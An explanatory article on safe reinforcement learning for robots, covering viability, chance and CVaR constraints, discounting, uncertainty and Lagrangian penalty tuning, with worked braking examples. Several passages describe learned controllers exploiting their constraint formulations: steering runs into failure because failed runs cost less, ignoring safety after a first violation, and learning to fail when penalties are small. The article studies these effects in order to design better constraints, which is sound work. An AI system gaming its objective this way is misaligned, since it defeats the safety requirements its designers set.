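# Long-term safety and uncertainty in safe reinforcement learning for robots

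## Why a robot can be safe now and still be bound to fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a numerical score, and the training program adjusts the controller to make higher scores more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the robot may do. For example, it must not hit a person, fall over or drive a joint past its stop. Checking such a limit at one instant is usually easy. But because robots have momentum, a robot that is within its limits now may already be unable to avoid breaking one. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) use "long-term safety" for the stronger requirement that the robot stay within its limits both at the current step and along the trajectories that follow from it.

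The basic terms are few. The state s is a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as position and speed. An action a is a command, such as a braking force. The dynamics are the rule, often partly random, that turns a state and an action into the next state. The reward r(s, a) is the score for one step. The policy π, usually a neural network, maps each state to an action. One run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out, is an episode. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

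r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. The discount factor also sets roughly how far ahead training looks. If every step had a chance of 1 − γ of ending the run, the run would last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use this equivalence to set the horizon of a safety requirement. With γ = 0.99 it comes to 100 steps. The cut-off is soft, though. As Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, point out, a large enough reward or penalty still counts from far away.

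Safe reinforcement learning also needs a constraint function k(s), which is positive when the state violates the limit and zero or negative otherwise. For a robot that must not hit a wall at distance d, the simplest choice is k(s) = −d.

### A robot that can no longer stop

Take a robot that drives at 2 m/s straight toward a wall 0.8 m away, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Write v for its speed and b for its strongest deceleration. Under full braking the speed after t seconds is v − bt, so the robot comes to rest after v/b seconds. In that time it covers

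v(v/b) − ½b(v/b)² = v²/2b.

It avoids the crash exactly when this distance is no more than d, which gives the condition

v² ≤ 2bd.

Here v² is 4 and 2bd is only 3.2, so the robot needs 1.0 m to stop but has 0.8 m. Full braking reduces the impact speed to √(v² − 2bd) = √0.8, or about 0.9 m/s, but cannot prevent the crash, which comes about 0.55 seconds from now. If the robot makes 50 decisions a second (a round figure for illustration), k(s) stays negative for 27 more steps.

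The mistake came earlier. The robot's margin, d − v²/2b, is the distance it would have to spare if it braked fully from now on. Coasting reduces the margin by v meters per second, full braking holds it constant, and no action can raise it while the robot is still approaching the wall. The margin is now −0.2 m. If the robot had been coasting at 2 m/s, the margin passed zero a tenth of a second ago, five decisions back. So about 33 decisions separate the last moment when braking would have worked from the first positive value of k(s), and a learning algorithm that receives only k(s) has to connect the two.

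The condition applies wherever something has to stop. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, derived the same stopping distance for a point robot on a line. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same problem for a robot and a wall. The states from which the robot can't avoid hitting the wall are separated from the rest by a parabola in the plane of position and speed. Because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, a robot at 4 m/s needs 4 m to stop. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) applies the inequality to robot arms, where the end of a joint's range takes the place of the wall. The joint's speed after the next control step may not exceed the square root of twice its maximum deceleration times the angle it has left.

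A robot can also be bound to fail for reasons other than speed. Eisele and colleagues give the example of a car whose engine is too weak to climb back up the slope it is on. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, imagines a small airplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors and has no maneuver that would get it out. The airplane is bound to crash even before it enters the cave, from the point where it can no longer avoid entering.

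A controller that rejects only actions that cause a collision at the next step does not help in any of these cases, because it has nothing to reject until the collision is one step away. Looking a little further ahead may not be enough either. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a car that approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at up to 10 m/s², in steps of 0.1 seconds. The controller used a model of the car to replan at every step, but it was required to keep the distance to the obstacle positive for only a limited number of planned steps. Braking also reduced its reward. When that number of steps was small, some cars that started with enough room to stop still crashed. Gentle braking earned more reward until the obstacle came within those steps, and by then the car could not stop in time. When the constraint covered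 more steps, the car avoided a crash from more starting states.

Fraichard notes that in a static environment, such as one with a fixed wall, a robot only needs to look ahead by its stopping time, which here is one second, or 50 decisions. When objects move, there is in general no look-ahead time that is sure to be enough.

### Safe, viable and feasible

The example separates several properties that everyday language runs together.

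A state s is *safe* if k(s) ≤ 0, which means it violates no constraint now, regardless of what happens later. The robot at 0.8 m is therefore safe. *Failure* means entering a state with k(s) > 0.

A state is *viable* if it is safe and at least one policy can avoid failure from it over the stated horizon. The robot's state at 0.8 m is not viable, but it would be at 1.5 m and the same speed. Mathematicians call the set of states that are viable forever the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues stress that a robot outside the kernel fails within finite time, whatever its controller does.

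A state is *feasible under a policy* if that policy never violates the constraint from there. Suppose a policy brakes at only 1 m/s², perhaps because training rewarded a smooth ride. From 2 m/s it needs 2 m to stop. The state at 1.5 m is then viable but not feasible under this policy, because the policy brakes too gently. More training might fix that, but no amount of training can make the state at 0.8 m feasible. In Yang and colleagues' braking task, the set of feasible states started small under a barely trained policy and expanded as training went on.

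*Forward invariance* is a property of a set of states: once inside, the controlled robot never leaves. The set of safe states does not have it, since the robot at 0.8 m leaves that set under every policy. The set v² ≤ 2bd has it under some policies and not others. A policy that coasts up to the wall leaves the set, while one that brakes fully as soon as the margin reaches zero stays inside. (With 50 decisions a second it must brake slightly early, because one more step of coasting at 2 m/s costs 4 cm.)

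Forward invariance is useful because it lets a designer ensure safety over the whole future by checking one step at a time. Suppose a set contains only safe states, and from every state in it, some action keeps the robot in the set. Then the robot stays safe as long as each action's next state is in the set. Checking only whether the robot is touching a wall is just as quick, but it doesn't show whether the robot can still avoid hitting the wall later.

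Finding the set is the hard part, although with one position and one speed its boundary takes only a line of algebra. For other systems, the classical method described in *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) lays a grid over all states, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the wall example needs 10,000 points, while an arm with six joints needs 10²⁴ because it has twelve variables, six angles and six speeds. La Rocca and colleagues instead compute states that lie exactly on the boundary and train a neural network on them. They tested this on systems with up to six variables, and Derajić reports learned approximations for systems with up to 13. Both use a neural network to approximate the exact set, so the answer can be wrong near the boundary, where accuracy matters.

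Papers use the same terms differently, which complicates comparisons between them. Eisele and colleagues note that researchers use "safe states" sometimes for states that violate no constraints now and sometimes for viable ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, uses "safe set" only for states that remain safe under the limits of the control system. "Feasible" is even more ambiguous. In control theory it often describes an optimization problem that has a solution, and Yang and colleagues further divide it into "initially" and "endlessly" feasible.

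| Work | Violates nothing now | Failure still avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Günster and colleagues | safe | no separate name; "feasible" refers to one policy |
| Eisele and colleagues | safe | viable |
| Massiani and colleagues | outside the failure set | viability kernel, or "largest safe set" |
| Derajić | constraint set | maximal safe set |
| La Rocca and colleagues | feasible | viable |
| Yang and colleagues | constrained set | maximum endlessly feasible region |

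Signs differ too. Derajić's constraint function is positive when all is well, the opposite of k(s).

### When the obstacle has plans of its own

A robot can avoid hitting a wall by stopping, but this is not enough if a person keeps walking toward it at speed w. The robot then has to stop and back away at least as fast as the person, and Fraichard shows that the distance it needs becomes (v + w)²/2b. For the robot at 2 m/s and a person at 1 m/s, this is 2.25 m, compared with 1.0 m for a wall.

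Fraichard then looked at museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had moved among crowds without noticeable collisions. Most of their collision-avoidance methods treated moving people as stationary, and the one that did account for motion did so only up to a fixed time ahead. Fraichard conjectured that the people had been avoiding the machines, a claim he admitted was provocative. He offered no experiment to support it, but it is a fair reason to be cautious about safety records collected among cooperative humans.

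A robot cannot count on other agents to cooperate. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes ATACOM, a method that confines a learning robot to actions that respect its constraints, and says that it had not solved the safety problem. ATACOM could enforce constraints on the state at each time step, such as joint limits and fixed obstacles. But if a constraint also depended on things the robot does not control, ATACOM's developers could not promise that it would hold over a whole trajectory. They gave the example of a prey animal that may dodge each of several predators at every step, yet can still be herded into a corner. Long-term safety, they wrote, "requires reasoning at trajectory level". Three of the four developers, Puze Liu, Davide Tateo and Jan Peters, also co-wrote the 2024 work by Günster and colleagues, which takes up that problem.

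As with the wall, the prey at some point moved from a state with an escape to a state without one, without violating any constraint. Here, however, the position of that point depends on what the predators will do. One response is to assume the worst. Derajić defines a robust version of the safe set, in which the robot must be able to stay safe against every strategy an opponent could follow, including one that reacts instantly to the robot's own action. This guarantee also covers every less capable opponent. However, the robust set is smaller, and it may be empty if the predators are fast and numerous enough.

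### Small risks over many steps

So far, this section has assumed that each state either leads to failure or does not. Real robots slip and get inaccurate sensor readings, so a designer has to work with probabilities of failure. Even a small probability at each step can add up to a large one over a long run.

Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions a second and has a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each one, independently of the others. Its chance of staying safe for 20 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 37%.

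At 50 decisions per second, a robot makes 180,000 decisions in an hour. To keep the risk of failure over that hour at 1%, the risk p per decision must satisfy (1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99, which gives p ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 5.6 failures in 100 million decisions.

This calculation assumes that the risk at each moment is independent of the others, which is false for a moving robot. A robot that clears a shelf by 10 cm will almost certainly still clear it a fiftieth of a second later. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) examines the two usual shortcuts, adding the risks at points along a path and multiplying the chances of safety. As more points are added to the same path, the sum goes to infinity and the product puts the probability of collision at 1, whatever the true risk is. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) also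 objects that, under the independence assumption, every path would almost surely end in a collision.

If failures are correlated across stops, the true figure can be much higher than 37%. Suppose one robot in 1,000 has a dead brake and the others have perfect ones. The chance that a randomly chosen robot's brake fails on any given stop is 0.1%, as before. After 1,000 stops, however, 99.9% of the fleet is unharmed, because only the robots with dead brakes ever fail.

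By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the chances of failure at each step, whether or not the failures are correlated. Dividing the hourly target of 1% by 180,000 steps again gives about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸, so a robot that stays within this limit at every step meets the target. However, the limit may be far stricter than necessary. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) describes a planner that uses the sum as its risk estimate and then shifts the allowed risk between points on the path so that the robot's motion is less restricted.

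However, correlation between steps is not reassuring when danger builds up over time. In the wall example, the risk of collision is zero for 27 steps and then certain. An average risk measured over calm stretches of driving would not predict the collision. The exact probability of staying safe is the product of each step's probability of being safe given everything that came before it, but a designer seldom knows those probabilities.

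### A slippery floor and an unknown brake

So far we have assumed that the dynamics are known. A robot that learns has to estimate them, and its predictions can be uncertain for two reasons.

Suppose the robot is 1.2 m from the wall, again moving at 2 m/s. On a dry floor it stops in 1.0 m. But on one approach in twenty, at random, the floor is wet, which halves the braking to 1 m/s², so the robot needs 2.0 m and crashes. Records of ten thousand approaches would give a precise estimate of how often the floor is wet, but they would not help predict whether it will be wet on the next approach. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, randomness in the system itself, which more data does not remove.

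Suppose instead that the floor is always dry but nobody has measured the brake, so b could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s² and the stopping distance anything from 1.33 m down to 0.8 m. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and a few test stops on open floor would remove most of it. Until then, it is unclear whether some states are viable. In the original example, the robot was 0.8 m from the wall and bound to hit it with b = 2, but with b = 2.5 it would just manage to stop.

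The wet floor and the unknown brake call for different responses. On a floor that might be wet, the robot can slow to about 1.5 m/s at 1.2 m from the wall, so that it could stop even in the wet, or its designer can accept a 5% chance of a crash. The designer will always face this choice. With an unknown brake, the robot can assume b = 1.5 for now and keep below 1.9 m/s, then speed up as measurements come in, to a limit of about 2.4 m/s if the brake turns out to be strong.

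The risks from wet floors and weak brakes also accumulate differently. If wet floors occur independently on each approach, a robot that ignores them has only a 36% chance of completing 20 approaches without a failure. A weak brake is weak on every approach, so the stops succeed or fail together, as in the fleet with one bad robot.

The division between randomness and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the robot's sensors. With a camera that can detect wet floor, for example, a robot can foresee a wet patch that would otherwise be a random event. Much of the work on learned models still relies on this division. Eisele and colleagues, for instance, train several neural networks to predict the next state, treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and train their safety mechanism to keep the robot where that uncertainty is low. Staying in those regions is especially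 important because prediction errors can build up over many steps.

For aleatoric uncertainty, they change the requirement instead. If the noise has no upper limit, even the best policy will eventually meet a disturbance it cannot handle. They therefore call a state viable if some policy keeps the robot safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. For the robot that makes 50 decisions a second, the hourly target corresponds to T = 180,000 and δ = 0.01.

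## Stating what must hold over the whole trajectory

A designer has to write a safety limit as a formula before a robot can train under it, and different formulas permit different kinds of failure. Suppose a mobile robot must keep its distance from people, and an episode lasts 20 seconds, or T = 1,000 steps at 50 decisions a second. Let Uₜ be 1 if the state at step t violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Then N = U₁ + U₂ + … + U_T is the number of unsafe steps in the episode.

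### Six forms of requirement

A *hard constraint* applies at every step of every run:

k(sₜ) ≤ 0 for all t.

A hard constraint permits no violation. It makes sense for a joint stop or a fixed wall, provided the designer knows the dynamics well and can bound the disturbances. Günster and colleagues point out that a controller generally can't enforce a hard constraint in a random environment, so the designer has to limit the probability of a violation instead.

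A *chance constraint per step* limits the risk at each moment separately:

P(k(sₜ) > 0) ≤ η for all t.

At any given time, at most a fraction η of runs may violate the constraint. The formula does not limit how many runs violate it at least once, so it suits brief violations that do no lasting harm. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give the example of a building that reaches 26 °C in summer when the target is 23 °C. Planners for robots under uncertainty often use this form, but Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, object that it does not guarantee safety over a whole task, especially when the task's duration is unknown.

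A *joint chance constraint* covers the whole horizon at once:

P(k(sₜ) > 0 for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ.

A constraint that the whole trajectory stay safe treats one unsafe step the same as a thousand. This suits collisions and falls, where the first violation does the damage. But the constraint is hard to work with. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), most researchers approximate it or add assumptions about the system.

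An *expected cumulative cost* limits an average:

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here c is the non-negative cost of each step (Uₜ, for instance), γ is the discount factor and d is the budget. The problem of maximizing expected reward under such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so methods built for one can be applied to the other. This form suits wear or energy use, where only the long-run total matters.

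An *almost-sure budget* drops the average and applies to every run:

P(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this constraint is stricter than the expected-cost form. It suits quantities that can run out, such as the time a motor may spend above its rated temperature. With d = 0, it amounts to a hard constraint.

A *CVaR constraint* lies between the average and the worst case:

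CVaR_α(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)) ≤ d.

CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average cost over the worst 1 − α of runs, or the worst 5% when α = 0.95. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary average, and moving it toward 1 approaches the worst case. For the same d, an almost-sure budget therefore implies the CVaR constraint, which implies the expected-cost limit. CVaR suits problems where a long or violent violation is much worse than a short one. Günster and colleagues apply a version of it at each state to the violations still to come.

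The designer also has to decide when the requirement starts to apply. Wachi and colleagues found that algorithms that limit cumulative cost are usually designed to meet the limit once training has finished, while those that impose a hard limit at every step are usually designed to meet it during training as well.

### What an average hides

Suppose a robot is allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, without discounting. A robot that comes too close for half a second in every episode meets this budget. So does one that keeps its distance throughout 97.5% of episodes but is too close for all 1,000 steps of the remaining 2.5%, since 0.025 × 1,000 = 25. Whether each robot satisfies the constraint depends on which of the six forms is used.

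| Requirement | 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 2.5% of episodes unsafe throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | fails | fails |
| Chance per step, η = 2.5% | passes, if the unsafe steps are spread evenly over time | passes |
| Joint chance, δ = 5% | fails (100% of episodes) | passes (2.5%) |
| Expected cost, d = 25 | passes | passes |
| Almost-sure budget, d = 25 | passes | fails |
| CVaR over the worst 5%, d = 25 | passes (25) | fails (500) |

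The figure is 500 because half of the worst 5% of episodes have 1,000 unsafe steps and the other half have none. Like the expected cost, the per-step chance constraint misses the difference because it also averages over runs, one step at a time.

The joint chance constraint and CVaR rank the two robots in opposite order, and which ranking is right depends on what "too close" means. If it means a collision, a robot that collides in 2.5% of episodes is far better than one that collides in all of them. If it means mild discomfort, half a second of it in every episode may be preferable to following a few people around for 20 seconds.

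*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a small task in which the same thing happens to an optimal policy. Each move left earns one point and does one unit of damage, and a move right ends the episode. Under an almost-sure damage budget of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then stops. Under an expected-damage limit of 5, the best policy the paper describes goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn five points on average, but the random one does no damage in one episode in six and more than 10 units in about 13% of episodes.

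Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, object to expected costs for this reason and instead require the total cost to stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ. This limits how often runs exceed d, but not by how much. With d = 25 and δ = 5%, both robots in the table would satisfy the constraint.

### From an expected count to a probability

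An average can still guarantee a probability if the budget is far below one step. A violation occurs somewhere in the episode exactly when N ≥ 1. By Boole's inequality, the chance of that is at most the sum of the risks at each step, and this sum equals the expected value of N because each Uₜ is 0 or 1:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = P(U₁ = 1) + … + P(U_T = 1).

If the designer caps the expected number of unsafe steps at δ, the probability of any violation is also at most δ. Wachi and colleagues prove this result.

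The converse does not hold, because a robot can have only a 1% probability of a violation and still exceed the cap of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps. If it falls over at the first step in 1% of runs and lies on the floor for the rest of a 1,000-step episode, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, a thousand times the cap.

A cap on the expected number of unsafe steps can even favor the policy that is more likely to fail. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a three-step task. One policy fails at the first step with probability 0.1 and stays in violation, so it averages 0.3 unsafe steps. Another fails with probability 0.2, but only at the last step, so it averages 0.2 unsafe steps. Minimizing the expected count therefore selects the policy that fails twice as often. The designer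 can avoid this by counting only the first violation in each run, because the count is then 0 or 1 and its average equals the probability of failure.

### Discounting as a hidden horizon

The proof gave every step the same weight, but training usually discounts later steps. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is 2 seconds at 50 decisions a second. A violation 10 seconds (500 steps) ahead has weight 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, so about 150 such violations count as much as one now.

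With this discounting, a budget of 25 enforces very little of the original requirement. A robot that violates the constraint at every step forever has a discounted total of 100. If it stays safe for the first 138 steps, which take less than three seconds, and violates the constraint at every step after that, the total is 100 × 0.99¹³⁸ ≈ 24.98. The robot is therefore within budget, even in the almost-sure sense, despite being unsafe for the other 862 steps of its episode.

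Discounting also weakens the link between expected counts and probabilities. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They allow an expected δ/T violations per step in an episode of T steps, and discount both the allowance and the violations. A policy can then delay its violations until the end, when they are discounted most, so the guaranteed limit on the probability of failure rises from δ to δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the episode. They trained a humanoid robot in 10-second episodes with 50 decisions a second, so T = 500. At γ = 0.99, κ would be about 30, and a nominal limit of 1% would guarantee only that the probability of failure is at most about 30%. At γ = 0.999, κ would be about 1.3.

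Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the limit stricter. Mestres and colleagues kept the discounted cost in their experiments because it worked better. When they trained directly on the joint chance constraint, learning tended to stall, possibly because the constraint gives only one yes-or-no signal per episode.

A budget of exactly zero avoids the problem. Every weight γᵗ is positive, so only a run with no violations can total zero.

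### Why the requirement must name its horizon

One might hope to remove discounting and simply require safety forever. But as noted earlier, unbounded noise generally rules this out. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, show why with a system of one line:

xₜ₊₁ = uₜ + dₜ,

where uₜ is the action and dₜ is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system is safe while x stays between −1 and 1. The best action is always u = 0, and even then x leaves the safe range at the next step with a probability of about 32%. The chance of lasting ten steps is about 2%. Making the safe range wider only delays the failure. With limits at five standard deviations, the risk per step falls to about 6 in 10 million, but at 50 decisions a second this still adds up to roughly 10% an hour. Whenever the risk at each step stays above some fixed positive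 number, whatever has happened so far, the probability of surviving T steps shrinks toward zero as T grows.

Cosner and colleagues therefore use the *K-step exit probability*, the chance that the system leaves the safe set within K steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) takes the same approach for systems with normally distributed disturbances. One of the older bounds that Cosner and colleagues review shows how the horizon enters. Suppose a safety margin h, positive when all is well, can never exceed B, and its expected value drops by at most c per step. Then the exit probability is at most

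1 − (h₀ − cK)/B,

where h₀ is the margin at the start. A drone that starts with the maximum margin of 1 m and loses at most 0.1 mm per step on average has an exit probability of no more than 5% over 500 steps. After 10,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and is useless.

If disturbances are bounded, so that no gust can exceed a known strength, a controller may be able to keep the robot inside a forward-invariant set indefinitely. Lew and colleagues prove a safety guarantee of this kind that does not depend on how long the task takes. Real disturbances have physical limits, but assuming the worst gust at every step makes the robot very cautious, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates that gust.

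### Controllers that fail on purpose

A joint chance constraint with a specified horizon can make failure optimal, even though it seems the natural requirement for a robot that must not crash. If the constraint allows 40% of runs to fail, and a failed run scores better on the control objective than a successful one, the optimal controller steers some runs into failure that it could have kept safe. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues described this flaw in 2023, and Schmid, Miller and colleagues set out to repair it in 2026.

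The 2026 work illustrates this with a single decision. Doing nothing has zero cost but always fails, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The policy must succeed with a probability of at least 25%. The lowest-cost policy that meets this requirement tries with probability 50% and otherwise does nothing. It succeeds exactly 25% of the time at an average cost of 0.5, although always trying would succeed 50% of the time.

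This may be acceptable when a violation is reversible, but if it means a crash, the money saved on failed runs is worthless. Schmid and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline, which has no interest in the fuel bill of flights that crash. They therefore minimize cost only over safe runs. Their method minimizes E[aC] subject to E[aS] ≥ α, where C is the cost of a run, S is 1 if the run is safe and 0 otherwise, and α is now the required probability of safety. The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines whether a run counts. Unsafe runs get a = 0, so failing no longer lowers the average. Safe runs whose cost is above a threshold also get a = 0, because otherwise the controller could improve its average by crashing whenever a run became expensive.

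The two formulations were compared on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target within 15 steps, using as little drive effort as possible, with a success probability of about 60%. Each average comes from 1,000 runs.

| Environment | Safe runs, standard | Safe runs, repaired | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
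| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

Under the standard formulation, failed runs had a cost below 1 because the vehicle mostly stayed near its starting point. Under the repaired formulation, the vehicle failed while attempting risky shortcuts, and the cost of safe runs fell by 1% to 24%. The average cost over all runs rose, from 9.84 to 12.53 in the simple environment, because the vehicle no longer stayed near the start.

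These figures come from dynamic programming, an exact method for systems small enough to divide into a grid. A robot with many joints would need reinforcement learning, and the repaired policies did worse when trained that way. In three of the four environments, their safe runs had slightly higher costs than those of the standard controller computed on the grid. The repair removes the incentive to fail, but it has not yet lowered costs in larger systems.

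### Policies that need a memory

In most reinforcement learning, a policy can choose actions from the current state alone. Under several of these requirements, however, the right action also depends on what has already happened in the run.

For the standard joint chance constraint, the state needs only one extra bit, which records whether the run has already violated the constraint. After the first violation, further violations carry no penalty, so the optimal controller ignores safety for the rest of the run. In a 2023 simulation, Schmid and colleagues compared such a controller with one that was penalized for every unsafe step. Both kept 90% of runs safe. After entering the forbidden area, the controller with the extra bit continued through it, while the other left as fast as it could. The average cost was 7,260 for the controller with the extra bit and 7,580 for the other.

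The repaired formulation needs the cost accumulated so far, because that decides whether a run will count. A cost budget needs the amount left. Wachi and colleagues write the remaining budget as

bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ, starting from b₀ = d,

and prove that a run stays within its total budget exactly when cₜ ≤ bₜ at every step. A requirement on the whole trajectory thus becomes a check at each step. Two robots at the same place and speed, one with 20 unsafe steps left and the other with none, may need to act differently, which they can do only if b is part of the state. Lu and Yi's policies use the remaining budget in the same way.

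The extra variable makes the problem larger. In the 2026 simulations, tracking the cost enlarged the grid from 2,500 positions to 562,500 cells.

### Two meanings of "with high probability"

Guarantees for learned policies often hold only "with high probability", which can refer to chance during a run or in the data. During a run, the floor may be wet or a person may step into the robot's path. The recorded transitions may also happen to be unrepresentative, leading the algorithm to a wrong conclusion about the robot.

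Lu and Yi treat the two probabilities separately. In their main theorem, δ is the largest permitted fraction of runs that go over budget, and ζ is the probability that the data mislead the algorithm. Suppose δ is 1%, ζ is 5%, and many teams each collect their own data and train their own policy. We would expect at least 95% of the teams to get a policy that goes over budget in no more than 1% of runs. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining policies, any of which might go over budget on every run. For a single run of a freshly trained policy, the total risk is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. A company that copies one policy to a thousand robots can't treat this 6% as the fleet's failure rate, because all the robots share the risk that the policy is bad. There is a 95% chance that the 1% limit holds for the whole fleet and a 5% chance that the fleet has no guarantee.

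The two probabilities also differ in how much data they require. In Lu and Yi's bound, which applies to systems with finitely many states, the number of samples depends on ζ only through a logarithm, so extra confidence in the data takes few additional samples. Certifying policies close to the permitted failure rate δ takes many more, because halving the margin below δ quadruples the corresponding part of the data requirement.

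Sometimes a high-probability safety guarantee limits only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) guarantees with high probability that the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The probability is over the data and the models that the algorithm samples, while the expectation is over the noise during a run. An individual run can therefore go far over budget even when the guarantee holds, as with the robot that spends 2.5% of its episodes too close to people.

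The confidence that Mestres and colleagues can guarantee also falls in proportion to the number of policy updates during training, because each update relies on a fresh batch of trial runs that has a small chance of being misleading. This confidence is separate from the δ in their safety constraint, which concerns violations during a ten-second episode. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of the theorem's conditions, including the number of trial runs per update, so the low violation rates they report for the humanoid and a drone are measured rather than guaranteed.

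## Training a policy under a trajectory-level constraint

The simplest way to train a policy under a safety requirement is to subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the robot fails. The training algorithm needs no other change. Choosing p is difficult because the robot will learn to fail if p is so small that failing yields more reward than staying safe.

### When a penalty is enough

For a hard constraint, Massiani and colleagues proved that there is a finite penalty threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the penalized reward avoids failure from all viable states. Such a policy also achieves as much reward as any safe policy can. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm.

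The threshold depends on how long a robot can keep collecting rewards after failure has become unavoidable. Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so the threshold grows exponentially with this delay. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf with a badly designed reward. The robot loses one point per second on the shelf, gains one per second while falling off it, and can stop losing points only by driving to the far end. With a discounting horizon of about one second, a penalty of 4.4 is enough to keep the robot on the shelf if the fall lasts one second, but a five-second fall requires a penalty of about 295.

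The robot that drove toward a wall had the same problem, because about 33 decisions separated its last chance to brake from the crash. With γ = 0.99, a crash penalty of 100 is worth 72 at the moment of the mistake, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth only 3. A designer who knows the stopping distance can do better by penalizing the robot as soon as its margin turns negative.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, a limit on the time to failure, and exactly computed values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates those values. Many popular algorithms also reward the policy for keeping its actions random, which helps exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that for these algorithms, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly. Above a finite threshold, however,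 the most probable action in each state is the right one, so the robot can be safe after training by always taking it.

Penalties work less well when the requirement permits some risk. Suppose a robot can either stay put for no reward or take a gamble that always ends in failure, and the constraint allows it to gamble 10% of the time. In Massiani and colleagues' version of this problem, the best policy is to always gamble if the penalty is below 10 and never gamble if it is above 10. At exactly 10, all policies score the same, so no penalty singles out the policy that gambles 10% of the time.

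According to *CSPO* (2026), very large penalties make the estimated direction of improvement noisier during training and can leave the policy too cautious.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically. Write J for the policy's expected reward, C for its expected cumulative cost and d for the budget. The algorithm runs the current policy to estimate J and C, then changes the policy to increase J − λC, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Finally it updates the multiplier:

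λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(C − d)),

where ρ is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

The Lagrange multiplier λ responds late to constraint violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the update for λ adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control and which tends to oscillate. As a made-up example, suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode, and each update raises λ by 0.01 for every unsafe step over budget. At λ = 1, the number of unsafe steps stays the same. For every 0.1 that λ is above 1, the number falls by one per update, and below 1 it rises at the same rate. When the number comes back down to 25, λ is still above 1, so the number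 keeps falling.

| Update | λ | Cost | Cost with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 21 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 5 | 21 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 29 | 26 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 45 | 26 |

λ rises until the fifth update, when the cost first drops below the budget. Because λ is then at its highest, the policy becomes far too cautious. λ then falls too low, and the cost climbs past the budget again. The cost averages about 25 over the whole cycle, but half of the policies are over budget.

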